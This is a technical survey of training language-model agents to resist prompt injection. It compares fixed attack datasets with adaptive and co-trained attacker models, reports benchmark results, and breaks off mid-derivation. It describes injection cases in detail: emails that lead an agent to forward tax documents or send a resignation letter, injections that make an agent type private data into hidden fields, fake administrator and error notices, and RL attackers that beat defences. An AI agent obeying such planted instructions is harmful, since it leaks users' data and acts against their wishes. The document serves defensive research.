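# Training against prompt injection: adaptive learned attackers compared with fixed attack datasets

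## Prompt injection and the two ways of supplying attacks in training

Prompt injection is an attack on applications built around a large language model. An attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the text contains instructions that conflict with those of someone the model should trust more. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A user asks a browser agent, a model that reads web pages and clicks and types on the user's behalf, to summarise the key points of their unread email. One of the messages is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an address the attacker controls. The agent has to read the message to do its task, and if it treats the instruction as the user's, it will forward the documents.

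In a test, OpenAI planted an email of this kind in an inbox and later asked its own browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

Developers can filter what an agent reads and restrict what it may do. They can also train the model itself to resist prompt injection, which requires example attacks. One option is to collect the attacks beforehand, from people or from another model, and leave the collection unchanged. The other is to run a second model during training that keeps searching for attacks that still work. The model being trained is the defender, and the model that writes the injections is the attacker.

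### What the defender should learn

Prompt injections can be direct or indirect. In a direct injection, the user of an application writes the attack, for example to make a translation service's model do something other than translate. In an indirect injection, the attack is in third-party material that the model processes, such as an email, a web page, a file or a tool result.

A jailbreak is a related attack in which a user tries to bypass the safety behaviour that a developer trained into a model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, point out that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak because the user is the adversary. Under indirect injection, the user has done nothing wrong and still wants their task completed.

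Models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they receive the developer's settings, the user's request and the contents of an email as one stretch of text. Markers show which role each message has, but nothing forces the model to rank the roles. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies this equal treatment of all messages as the structural cause of prompt injection. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared it to an operating system that gives every program, including a stranger's, full control of the machine.

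Their remedy was a ranking for the model to learn, the instruction hierarchy. System messages came first, then user messages, with tool output last. OpenAI has since added a level for application developers between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule with sets. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ contain every possible response. Take the roles from highest to lowest, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of role $i$. Then

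$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if the two sets overlap,} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No response can satisfy both, so the model follows the system message and declines. If the user had asked for an answer in Spanish, a response could satisfy both, and the model should comply.

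Read literally, though, the formula allows the email attack. An agent can summarise the inbox and also forward the tax documents, so the attacker's instruction counts as compatible with the user's. Wallace and colleagues had avoided this problem in 2024 by assuming that the model should ignore every instruction it encounters during browsing or tool use. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, gives tool messages and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates some to them. A user who writes "follow the setup steps in this file" has delegated such authority. The defender therefore has to work out where an instruction came from and whether anyone entitled to do so has adopted it, which is harder than spotting imperative sentences. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production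 models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Three kinds of training

A language model uses numbers called weights to assign probabilities to possible next pieces of text. Training adjusts these weights.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs paired with answers, and training makes those answers more probable. For indirect injections, Wallace and colleagues took existing browsing examples, inserted attacks into the search results, and kept the original answers as the targets. The model learned to respond as if the injected text were absent.

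Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, such as a plain summary and a summary after which the model forwards a document. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. Guo and colleagues class it as offline, meaning that it can train on stored responses instead of new ones generated as the model changes. *Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, named in the title of the 2026 paper on multi-level hierarchies, is a variant of DPO that includes the severity of a violation in the loss.

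Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from the model's own attempts. The model carries out a task from first message to last, which makes one rollout. A grader then gives the rollout a score, the reward, and training makes the choices in high-scoring rollouts more probable. Two algorithms recur in work on injection. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and credits the model for beating the prediction. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) runs the same task several times and compares the results. If rollout $g$ earns reward $r_g$, its advantage is

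$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If three of four GRPO rollouts of an attacked task earn a reward of 1 and the fourth earns −1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each success gets an advantage of about 0.58 and the failure about −1.73. If all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update, which is why Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) filter out such cases in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*. The advantages are also zero if all four fail. An attack is therefore useful under GRPO only while the defender resists it some of the time, and attacks in a fixed collection tend to stop meeting this condition as the defender improves.

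Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) observe in *GPT-Red* that supervised fine-tuning requires complete demonstrations of good behaviour, whereas RL needs malicious prompts and a way to grade the outcome. Because an attacker model can produce many such prompts, RL is well suited to training with a live attacker, although developers can also run RL on a fixed set of attacks.

### The two objectives

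Let $\theta$ stand for the defender's weights, $x$ for a task and $a$ for an attack. The loss $L(\theta; x, a)$ is high when the attack succeeds or the user's task goes undone, and low when the defender completes the task and ignores the attack. A fixed corpus of attacks defines a distribution $D$ over pairs of task and attack, and training looks for

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a) \sim D}\big[L(\theta; x, a)\big].$$

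In words: find the weights with the lowest average loss over the attacks in the collection. $D$ stays the same whatever the defender learns.

With an adapting opponent the attacks come from an attacker $\pi_\phi$, whose behaviour $\phi$ describes, and the problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; a \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[L(\theta; x, a)\big].$$

The attacker picks the attacks that give the current defender the highest loss, and training adjusts the defender's weights $\theta$ to keep that loss low. The distribution of attacks now depends on $\theta$.

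A defender's average failure rate on a fixed corpus can be much lower than its failure rate against an attacker who chooses which attacks to use. In a hypothetical corpus, 95% of attacks use style A and 5% use style B. The defender fails against 2% of style A attacks and 60% of style B attacks, so its average failure rate on the corpus is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. An attacker who can choose the style uses B every time and succeeds in 60% of runs.

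This is the usual complaint about fixed corpora, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue are small enough for models to overfit to the attack patterns in them. But training can only approximate the second objective, because no attacker searches all possible text. An attacker finds what its ability and number of attempts allow, so a low loss means robustness against that attacker and others like it. An attacker rewarded only for success may also keep repeating one trick, a danger that He and colleagues stress. The defender then trains on thousands of strings that all use the same idea, and style B can be missing from them just as it can from a fixed corpus.

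The formula also simplifies the contest by making every gain for the attacker an equal loss for the defender. Real reward schemes rarely do this. Wang and colleagues describe their game as zero-sum, yet both players receive −1 when the user's task fails without a leak. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call their game general-sum because, once an attack has failed, the defender's reward still depends on whether it finished the task. The order of the nesting can also change. In *MAGIC* (2026), which concerns harmful requests, the defender's best response is the inner problem, and the attacker learns to anticipate it.

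### From a fixed corpus to a co-trained attacker

Researchers use "online" and "adaptive" for several different arrangements. Ordered by how closely the attacks follow the defender, the main ones are these:

1. People write the attacks, or templates for them, before training begins.
2. A language model writes the attacks in advance, following a prompt from the developers.
3. Developers train an attacker by RL against a frozen model, store the injections that succeed, and train the defender on the store. He and colleagues do this in their method, RETA.
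4. An attacker with frozen weights probes the current defender during training, sees the result and revises its attempt, as in IH-Challenge.
5. Attacker and defender train together, and the weights of both change. This is co-training.
6. Co-training continues, but developers also save earlier versions of one or both models and bring them back as opponents. Wang and colleagues keep old attackers in their system, ARLAS, and CoER keeps old versions of both sides.

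The first three arrangements produce a fixed corpus, even when a heavily trained attacker wrote it. The browsing injections in the 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy, for example, came from an attacker trained by RL against the base model, so a fixed corpus need not be a list of crude "ignore previous instructions" messages. From the fourth arrangement onwards the attacker is online, because what it writes depends on the defender's current state. Even an attacker with frozen weights can be online, and its injections can get harder over a training run because it tests them on a defender that is improving.

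Opponent history addresses a weakness of plain co-training. A defender trained against only the latest attacker may forget how to resist an older style of attack, and the attacker can then return to it.

Some systems are hard to classify. OpenAI says it continuously trains its browser agent against its best automated attacker and prioritizes attacks that currently work, but it does not say whether the attacker's weights change during the same run. Others combine sources. Zhang and colleagues, for example, include fixed templates and clean tasks in co-training.

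If a co-trained defender beats one trained on human-written templates, the result doesn't show that adaptation made the difference. The co-trained defender faced attacks that responded to it, but it probably also faced more attacks, in more styles, from a stronger writer. Comparing more similar setups isolates the effect of adaptation better, for instance by having the same attacker supply a stored corpus to one defender and live attacks to another.

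### Measuring the result

Most of the measures use two values from each run. $I_{\text{atk}}$ is 1 if the attacker achieved the goal of the attack and 0 otherwise, and $I_{\text{task}}$ is 1 if the agent completed the user's task and 0 otherwise. Attack success rate (ASR) is the average of $I_{\text{atk}}$ over attacked runs, and lower is better for the defender. Utility under attack is the average of $I_{\text{task}}$ over the same runs. Safe task completion is the average of $I_{\text{task}}(1 - I_{\text{atk}})$, which is the share of those runs in which the agent completed the task and the attack failed. Clean utility is the share of tasks completed when no attack is present. Over-refusal means refusing or abandoning a legitimate request because it resembles an attack, and testing for it requires a separate set of such requests.

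Suppose three defenders each face ten attacked tasks, ten clean tasks and ten lookalikes. The figures are invented.

| Defender | ASR | Utility under attack | Safe task completion | Clean utility | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training against injection | 40% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 0% |
| Refuses everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Resists most attacks and keeps working | 10% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 10% |

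The model that refuses everything is useless, but it has the best ASR in the table because ASR measures only whether attacks succeed. Utility under attack doesn't distinguish the first defender from the last, since both score 80%. In three of its ten attacked runs, the first defender completed the user's task but also carried out the attack, as when an agent writes a good summary and also forwards the tax documents. Safe task completion excludes those runs.

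A model can easily learn to refuse too often during training. Guo and colleagues warn of shortcuts such as refusing whenever a password appears. They include tasks in which the system message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, and the model earns no reward for refusing them.

An ASR also depends on the attacker and the number of attempts. A static test uses attacks written without access to the defended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how that model responds and revises the attack. A held-out attacker took no part in the defender's training, so it gives some indication of whether resistance extends beyond the training opponent. In one experiment in *GPT-Red*, a test case counts as broken if at least one of several attacks succeeds. Under that rule, a defender that fails on 5% of single attempts would fail about 40% of cases, given ten independent attempts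 at each.

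## Training on a fixed corpus of attacks

Developers often build a fixed corpus by having a program add attacks to ordinary tasks. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a general dataset of instructions, many of which come with some text to work on. The instruction is to provide a recipe for a named dish, and the text is "Omelette". The program takes a question about the origins of yoga from another entry and puts it after "Omelette". A language model supplies an omelette recipe as the wanted response and an answer about yoga as the unwanted one. Training makes the recipe more probable and, if the method uses pairs, the yoga answer less probable.

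The question about yoga is harmless. It counts as an injection only because it appears in the text and the user didn't ask it, and the defender has to learn this distinction. A program can make thousands of pairs from an existing dataset, so nobody needs to write malicious requests by hand.

### From demonstrations to preference pairs

Wallace and colleagues' 2024 work on the instruction hierarchy was an early use of this method. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on demonstrations of the desired behaviour and reported large gains on injection benchmarks, but wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks" and planned more explicit adversarial training. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that "improved" was not good enough, because an attacker who fails more often will try harder until something works.

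StruQ, from the same year, also changed the input format by putting trusted instructions and untrusted data into separate types of message. The software that assembles the model's input keeps the data out of the instruction messages. Separation alone doesn't make a model ignore instructions in the data, so StruQ also fine-tunes the model on demonstrations with injected data. SecAlign, its successor, kept the separation but replaced the demonstrations with preference pairs.

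SecAlign trains with DPO. Let $y_w$ be the wanted response to a task with an injection and $y_l$ the unwanted one. For either response $y$, let $\rho(y)$ be the probability that the model in training gives it, divided by the probability that the same model gave it before training. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big],$$

where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ and $\beta$ sets how strongly a change in probability counts. At the start both ratios are 1, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Suppose training makes the recipe four times as probable as before and the yoga answer a hundredth as probable. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value SecAlign used, $m$ is 0.1 × (log 4 + log 100), or about 0.60, and the loss falls to about 0.44.

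The slope of the loss falls too. Its size is $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at the start and about 0.35 in the example. The better the model separates a pair, the less that pair influences the weights. A fixed corpus adds no harder pairs, so training slows once the model handles the existing attacks well, even if other attacks might still succeed.

### What the model can learn instead of the rule

SecAlign always placed the simulated injection at the end of the data. Its examples were meant to teach the model to ignore instructions in the data, but a model can fit them equally well by ignoring the last instruction in the input. Chen and colleagues found this behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, after training it with injections in that position. They gave it a system message with several instructions, followed by a user's request to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment.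 The request was the last instruction in the input, and the model returned an empty message.

Meta-SecAlign varies the position of the injection in its training examples. The injection follows the data in 45% of them and precedes it in another 45%. The remaining 10% use a forged piece of conversation, which has to come at the end and consists of a fake answer to the user's task followed by a fake new instruction. After this training, the model answered the rent request by calling the tool that reads files.

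SecAlign took its training responses from the dataset, where an older model, text-davinci-003, had written them. Meta-SecAlign instead generates them with the defender model itself, before training. The defender writes the wanted response when given only the clean task, and the unwanted response when given only the injected question. It doesn't have to be secure to do this, because it never sees the task and the injection together. This is meant to avoid teaching the defender another model's style along with the security rule.

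Chen and colleagues tested both changes on Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives results on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks of attacks on agents. In AgentDojo, the agents use tools for banking, travel, Slack and office tasks.

| Injection position in training | Writer of the responses | AgentDojo clean utility | AgentDojo ASR | InjecAgent ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 14.7% | 53.8% |
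| End only | The defender itself | 15.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Start or end | The defender itself | 84.5% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Start or end | text-davinci-003 | 15.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Start or end | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 28.5% |

The model trained with injections only at the end has an ASR of 0% in both columns, but it completes few of the clean AgentDojo tasks, and an agent that returns nothing cannot carry out an attack either. Varying the injection position raises clean utility by 69 points and ASR slightly. Clean utility is then well above the untrained model's 59.8%, which can't be due to resistance to injection alone because these tasks contain no attacks.

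The last three rows use the same recipe for attacks and differ only in who wrote the responses, yet InjecAgent ASR ranges from 0.5% to 28.5%. Some failures of a fixed corpus therefore come from its responses, and newer attacks would not fix them. Such failures may not show up in general tests. All three models scored about 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

A program can randomise an injection's position, so a model's reliance on position is easier to fix than its reliance on wording. He et al. argue that SecAlign and StruQ teach a model to recognise the style of the injections in training, but not to check whether its next action follows from the user's task. They give an example of an injection that has no imperative verbs and reads like the agent's own notes. It reports that Alice is the most active user of a channel and will get a link, in fact the attacker's, to celebrate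 her contributions. The example illustrates how a rewrite can avoid the usual cues, but it doesn't measure how much of the defended models' resistance depended on them.

Delimiters, the markers that separate one message from the next, offer another cue. The software can stop untrusted data from containing the real markers, but an attacker can still write imitations. In the tests by He and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign training on the small open model Llama-3.1-8B reduced the ASR of four families of fixed attack to at most 1.4%, but ChatInject, which imitates the format of a conversation, still reached 9.3%. ChatInject was also by far the strongest of the five against the undefended model, at 30.5%. The training cut its ASR by about 70%, compared with 84% or more for each of the others.

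### Reinforcement learning on fixed attacks

A defender trained by RL can also learn from a fixed set of attack strings. In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, by RL against fixed templates only. Its average ASR was 26.0% on five template families absent from training, compared with 33.3% for the undefended model. Against an evolutionary search that revised its injections based on earlier results, its ASR was 50.0%, compared with 57.5% for the undefended model. Clean utility fell from 61.9% to 44.3%.

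These gains are small and the loss of utility is large, which may be partly due to the choice of templates. The training templates had succeeded in only 6% to 17% of runs against the undefended model. Many groups of rollouts therefore probably contained no successful attack from the start, and in those groups the security reward contributed nothing to the update. RETA, the full method, collects stronger attacks from a trained attacker and rewards reasoning about the user's task, and its results were much better. Since RETA's defender also trains on a stored set, the weak result is better evidence about RL on easy templates than about RL on fixed attacks in general.

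### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

A defended model can do well on a fixed test because the test contains the same familiar kinds of attack as its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), which He and colleagues credit with showing that adaptive attacks can invalidate evaluations based on fixed ones. The paper's evolutionary search uses a language model to propose several versions of an injection, tries them on the defended model, and uses another model to score the responses. The best versions become the starting point for the next round.

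He and colleagues tested seven defences on AgentDojo, using their own version of this search and five other adaptive attacks. Only Meta-SecAlign trained the agent's model. The others added reminders or delimiters to the prompt, filtered incoming text, or used a hidden check to detect a hijacked agent. For each defence, they compared the highest ASR from any fixed attack with the highest from any adaptive attack. The average across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. For Meta-SecAlign alone, it rose from 4.5% to 25.0% on Qwen3-4B and from 9.3% to 20.0% on Llama-3.1-8B.

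However, the two sets of tests used different cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive attacks, which take far more resources, ran on only 40, ten from each of AgentDojo's four task suites. The selection favoured vulnerable cases, because at least one simple template had to have already beaten the undefended model in each. Some of the rise must therefore come from the choice of cases. Even with no defence, the highest ASR on Qwen3-4B rose 11.3 points, from 46.2% in the fixed tests to 57.5% in the adaptive ones, and on Llama-3.1-8B it rose 4.5 points. The average rise across the defences was larger on both models, as expected if the attackers were also finding ways around the defences.

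The small number of cases adds uncertainty. An ASR of 25.0% on 40 cases is ten successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. The result also varies with the attacker. Against Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3-4B, two of the six adaptive attacks succeeded in only 5% of cases, while the evolutionary search reached 25%.

These attackers were also far from the strongest possible. By design, a simple template could break each of the 40 cases on the undefended model, yet the best adaptive attack broke only 57.5% of them. A better attacker would presumably have found more failures in the defended models. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) reports that the original evolutionary search used Gemini 2.5 Pro at its highest reasoning setting to write the attacks, with a budget of 800 queries. He et al. allowed their search 200 runs of the defended agent for each case.

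*Learning to Inject* introduces AutoInject, an attack that trains its attacker by RL. This is difficult against a well-defended model because almost every early attempt fails, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. AutoInject therefore adds a second reward, so that one failed attempt can receive more than another. This reward comes from a separate model, usually GPT-4o-mini, which compares each new attempt with the best attack text found so far and judges whether the new one looks more likely to succeed. The attacker is a small model with 1.5 billion weights. It writes up to 30 tokens, or word fragments, after a fixed message that is worded as if the user had sent it, and it has up to 260 tries at each combination of user task and attack goal.

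Chen, Zhang and Tramèr tested AutoInject on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, using 32 combinations. Five of six standard templates never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded once, for an ASR of 3.12%. AutoInject succeeded seven times, for an ASR of 21.88%. Because the test was so small, the 95% interval for AutoInject runs from about 11% to 39%. Unlike He and colleagues, they used the tasks that AgentDojo ranks as hardest, which may have lowered the ASR.

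The comparison also gives AutoInject many tries and each template only one. An experiment on an ordinary model, GPT-5-nano, indicates how much the extra tries matter. On the banking tasks, the full attack had an ASR of 36.57%. When the researchers froze the attacker's weights and removed the comparison reward, so that it only wrote many candidates and kept the best, the ASR was still 17.36%. Repeated sampling by an untrained attacker therefore accounted for nearly half of the success on that model. Nobody has reported the same breakdown for Meta-SecAlign, so its 21.88% reflects learning and repeated sampling combined.

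Chen, Zhang and Tramèr conclude that RL-based attacks lie outside the training distribution of any defence trained on a fixed set. Their result fits that explanation, but they did not attack the same model trained against an online attacker, and that model might have failed too.

Meta-SecAlign also did better under adaptive attack than any of the other six defences in the study by He and colleagues. Averaged over all six attacks, its attack success rate on Qwen3-4B was 12.5%, compared with 32.1% for the undefended model and 16.3% for the next best defence. Its training corpus contained no agent tasks, only general instructions with other instructions inserted into them. Training on these simple fixed attacks gave the model some protection against harder ones.

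### The case for fixed data

A fixed corpus has practical advantages for research. Other groups can train on exactly the same examples, and anyone can read them. When the model in SecAlign learned a shortcut and began returning empty messages, the researchers could check where the injections stood in the training data, change only that, and train again. With a live attacker, the attacks would have changed between the two runs as well. With a fixed corpus, the task also stays the same throughout training. A falling loss on held-out examples therefore means that the defender is improving at a known task, whereas in co-training the loss can also fall because the attacker has got worse.

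Because a fixed corpus does not change, researchers can also use it to compare training objectives. If two defenders train on identical attacks and one resists much better, the difference must come from something other than fresh attacks. Such comparisons are relevant to the argument that developers should improve the training objective before they invest in a live attacker.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran such a test in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. They followed SecAlign's recipe to build a corpus of 500 tasks with an injection, each paired with the same task without one, and 500 ordinary prompts to preserve helpfulness. No attacker took part in training. They compared two ways of teaching a model to behave as if the injection were absent.

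Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the model's output. The undefended model first responds to the clean task, writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought) and then its answer. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the defender to produce the same text when the injection is present. For a reasoning model, that text can be thousands of tokens long.

Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal state before it starts to write. At every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. The clean and the injected prompt differ in the middle but end with the same few markers, about six tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. ACT trains the defender so that its hidden states at those tokens match the ones the undefended model had on the clean prompt:

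$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{t} \big\| h_{\theta}(x_{\text{injected}})[\ell, t] - h_{\text{ref}}(x_{\text{clean}})[\ell, t] \big\|^2.$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the layers, $t$ runs over the shared final tokens, and $h$ is the hidden state. If the states match closely, the model begins its answer in nearly the same state as it would without the injection. The loss contains no target text, and the compute it requires doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

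Shah and colleagues trained five reasoning models in both ways, on fixed attacks and against a learned attacker, and tested them on AlpacaFarm, a set of single-turn tasks in which the attacker tries to make the response begin with "Hacked!". The fixed test used four kinds of template. For the adaptive test, they trained a new attacker by GRPO against each defended model, using about 19,200 training attempts. The attacker then wrote eight injections for each of 108 new tasks, and a task counted as broken if any of the eight worked.

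| Model | Fixed: undefended | Fixed: BCT | Fixed: ACT | Adaptive: undefended | Adaptive: BCT | Adaptive: ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 100.0% | 80.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 2.5% | 0.7% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 27.6% | 39.3% | 100.0% | 57.4% | 37.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6% | 17.8% | 34.2% | 90.9% | 42.6% | 49.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 100.0% | 98.1% | 96.3% |

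On Qwen3-8B, the two defenders have nearly the same ASR in the fixed test, 2.5% and 0.7%, but differ by 35 points under adaptive attack. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT does better against templates but ACT does better against the trained attacker, so a developer who relied on the fixed test would have picked the wrong method for that model. Part of the increase from fixed to adaptive ASR comes from the eight attempts per task, but both defenders faced the same number.

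The choice of loss can make a large difference even when the attacks stay the same, but ACT doesn't do better on every model. On Gemma-4-E4B, neither method prevented the attacks reliably, and a second set of figures in the paper gives both an ASR of 100%. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT had the lower ASR but cut accuracy on one set of clean tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%. On GPT-OSS-20B, ACT lowered the corresponding accuracy from 88.8% to 72.1%, while BCT lowered it only to 86.0%. Shah and colleagues also tuned several of ACT's training settings for each model but used a single recipe for BCT, which may have favoured ACT.

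They also trained Qwen3-8B with SecAlign's preference loss. The resulting model did poorly even against fixed attacks, with an attack success rate of 56.5% on AlpacaFarm, but this is weak evidence against preference training. They left out the 500 ordinary prompts, and they note that SecAlign's developers did not design the method for reasoning models. They also generated the unwanted responses by showing the undefended model the whole injected task. That model sometimes resists an injection, so some responses labelled as unwanted may have been correct. SecAlign avoids this by generating the unwanted response from the injected instruction alone.

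These results don't show that a better loss matters more than fresher attacks, because the experiment had no defender trained with the same loss against an online attacker. They also don't show whether ACT would help an agent, since every test was a single turn without tools. With ACT, the trained attacker still succeeded on between 37% and 96% of the tasks, depending on the model.

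## How attacker and defender are trained together

The trained attackers that broke through Meta-SecAlign and ACT were used only after the defenders' training had ended, so the defenders never learned from those failures. Co-training trains the attacker and defender in the same run. ARLAS (Wang and colleagues, October 2025) and CoER (Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), two systems for tool-using agents, specify the procedure in enough detail to follow step by step.

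### One iteration

ARLAS trains a web agent in a simulated browser. A run starts with a task such as booking the cheapest flight from New York to San Francisco. The agent's prompt also contains invented private data, including an email address and a password, which the agent may use only if the task requires it. At each step, the attacker reads the task and the current page's text and writes a new injection, which the software appends to a random line of the page. The agent then reads the altered page and makes one tool call, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker adds text after a flight listing asking for a technical support ticket with user identifiers, and the agent types the user's email address into a hidden field. A run lasts at most five steps. A program searches each tool call for the private data, and if it finds any, it records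 a leak and ends the run.

Each run in CoER has a fixed starting state, user task, attack goal and set of places where an injection can appear. The defender works on the task until a tool returns text containing one of these places. The software then pauses the run, gets an injection from the attacker, inserts it and lets the defender continue. Each place takes one injection, but a run can have several places, so the attacker can revise its approach. Before each new attempt, it receives a record of what the defender has visibly done since the last one and a note that the target action did not happen, but not the defender's private reasoning or system prompt. In one shopping task, the defender reacted to the first injection by deciding to search more broadly. In its next injection, the attacker claimed that the search results were incomplete and that the full catalogue required a verification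 procedure, which was the attack.

When a CoER run ends, one program checks the tool calls or the final state of the tools to see whether the attack succeeded. Another checks whether the defender completed the user's task.

CoER prompts its attacker with the exact tool call it has to provoke and six kinds of injection that have worked before, such as a notice from an administrator, a request from a colleague or a fake error message. Co-training therefore also uses some of the human knowledge that goes into a fixed set of templates.

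After the runs, ARLAS and CoER update the attacker and defender at the same time, whereas *MAGIC* freezes the attacker while it trains the defender, then does the reverse. *CoDeL* (2026) replaces attacker training with a tree search that combines and mutates attack seeds. It trains the defender through an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model.

After co-training, CoER fine-tunes the defender on 5,760 demonstrations. To produce these, two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carry out the training tasks while saved attackers from the co-training run try to hijack them. Zhang and colleagues keep the runs in which the task succeeded and the attack failed, and add some successful runs without injections. This last stage uses a fixed dataset, although co-trained attackers wrote the injections in it.

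### What each side earns

Both systems give rewards only at the end of a run.

| Outcome | ARLAS attacker | ARLAS defender | CoER attacker | CoER defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Attack fails, task completed | −1 | +1 | +0.05 | +1 |
| Attack fails, task not completed | −1 | −1 | +0.05 | −0.2 |

When its attack fails, the CoER attacker gets the 0.05 only if every injection it wrote in the run had the required format and contained some text. Otherwise it gets 0. A CoER defender that completes the task but also carries out the attack gets −1. In ARLAS the defender can't do both, because a leak ends the run.

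The averages show what each defender is training for. Let $S$ be the rate of safe task completion and $a$ the ASR. The remaining runs, a share of $1 - S - a$, are those in which the attack fails and the task does too. The defender's average reward is then

$$\text{ARLAS: } S - a - (1 - S - a) = 2S - 1,$$

$$\text{CoER: } S - a - 0.2\,(1 - S - a) = 1.2S - 0.8a - 0.2.$$

The ARLAS defender gains only by completing tasks safely. If it can't complete a task, it loses as much by stopping as by leaking the password. The CoER defender loses less by stopping, which affects how readily it gives up on a task.

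CoER's game is general-sum, not zero-sum, because the attacker's and defender's rewards don't add up to the same total after every run. The total is 0 after a successful attack. After a failed attack with valid injections, it is 1.05 if the defender completed the task and −0.15 if it did not. The attacker earns 0.05 in both of these cases, so it gains nothing by making the defender fail at its task.

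Researchers disagree about whether the game between attacker and defender should be zero-sum. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that it is inherently not zero-sum, because the two sides' goals differ but are not exact opposites. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) makes the rewards exact opposites and argues that this stabilises training and prevents solutions in which both sides' scores improve together. Both papers study harmful requests in chat. For prompt injection, a game that is not zero-sum seems closer to the threat. An attacker who wants a user's tax documents gains nothing if the agent breaks down, but one trained on a zero-sum reward would partly learn to cause breakdowns.

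### Why training starts with imitation

The attacker is rewarded only at the end of a run, so it learns little if it almost never succeeds. In tests on tasks outside the training set, Gemma 3 12B, one of the two models Wang and colleagues trained, extracted private data from an untrained copy of itself in about 2% of runs. ARLAS runs each task 16 times and compares the results. If every task had a 2% success rate, about 72% of these groups of 16 runs would contain no successful attack, and the attacker would learn nothing from them.

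ARLAS therefore begins with supervised fine-tuning. Larger models from the same families play both attacker and agent in 10,000 runs. Wang and colleagues keep the runs in which either one reached its goal, and each smaller model learns to imitate the successful examples of its own role. After this training, the attacker succeeded against the fine-tuned agent in 22% of test runs. At that rate, only about 2% of groups of 16 runs would contain no successful attack.

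CoER prepares only the attacker. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed2.0 attack the untrained defender, and Zhang and colleagues keep the 3,995 conversations in which the attack succeeded. The attacker learns to reproduce every turn of its side of these conversations, including early attempts that failed, so that it also learns how to revise an attack. Lack of reward was a smaller problem here because CoER's untrained attacker already succeeded in 38.8% of the runs in which the untrained defender reached an injection, perhaps because its prompt helps it so much. Imitation raised this rate to 49.6%. Zhang and colleagues also intended imitation to widen the range of attacks the attacker starts with.

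### From rewards to updates

ARLAS uses GRPO, and CoER uses PPO. The two algorithms differ mainly in how they divide credit for the final reward among the tokens a model wrote.

Under GRPO, every token in a run gets the same advantage, which depends only on how the run's reward compares with the rest of its group. If an agent ignores an injection but later clicks the wrong button, GRPO penalizes both actions equally, and only comparison across many runs can distinguish the good action from the bad one.

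PPO needs no group of runs. Its critic predicts the final reward at each point from what the model can see there. Let $V_j$ be the prediction just before token $j$, and $r_j$ the reward given at token $j$, which is zero except at the last one. CoER computes

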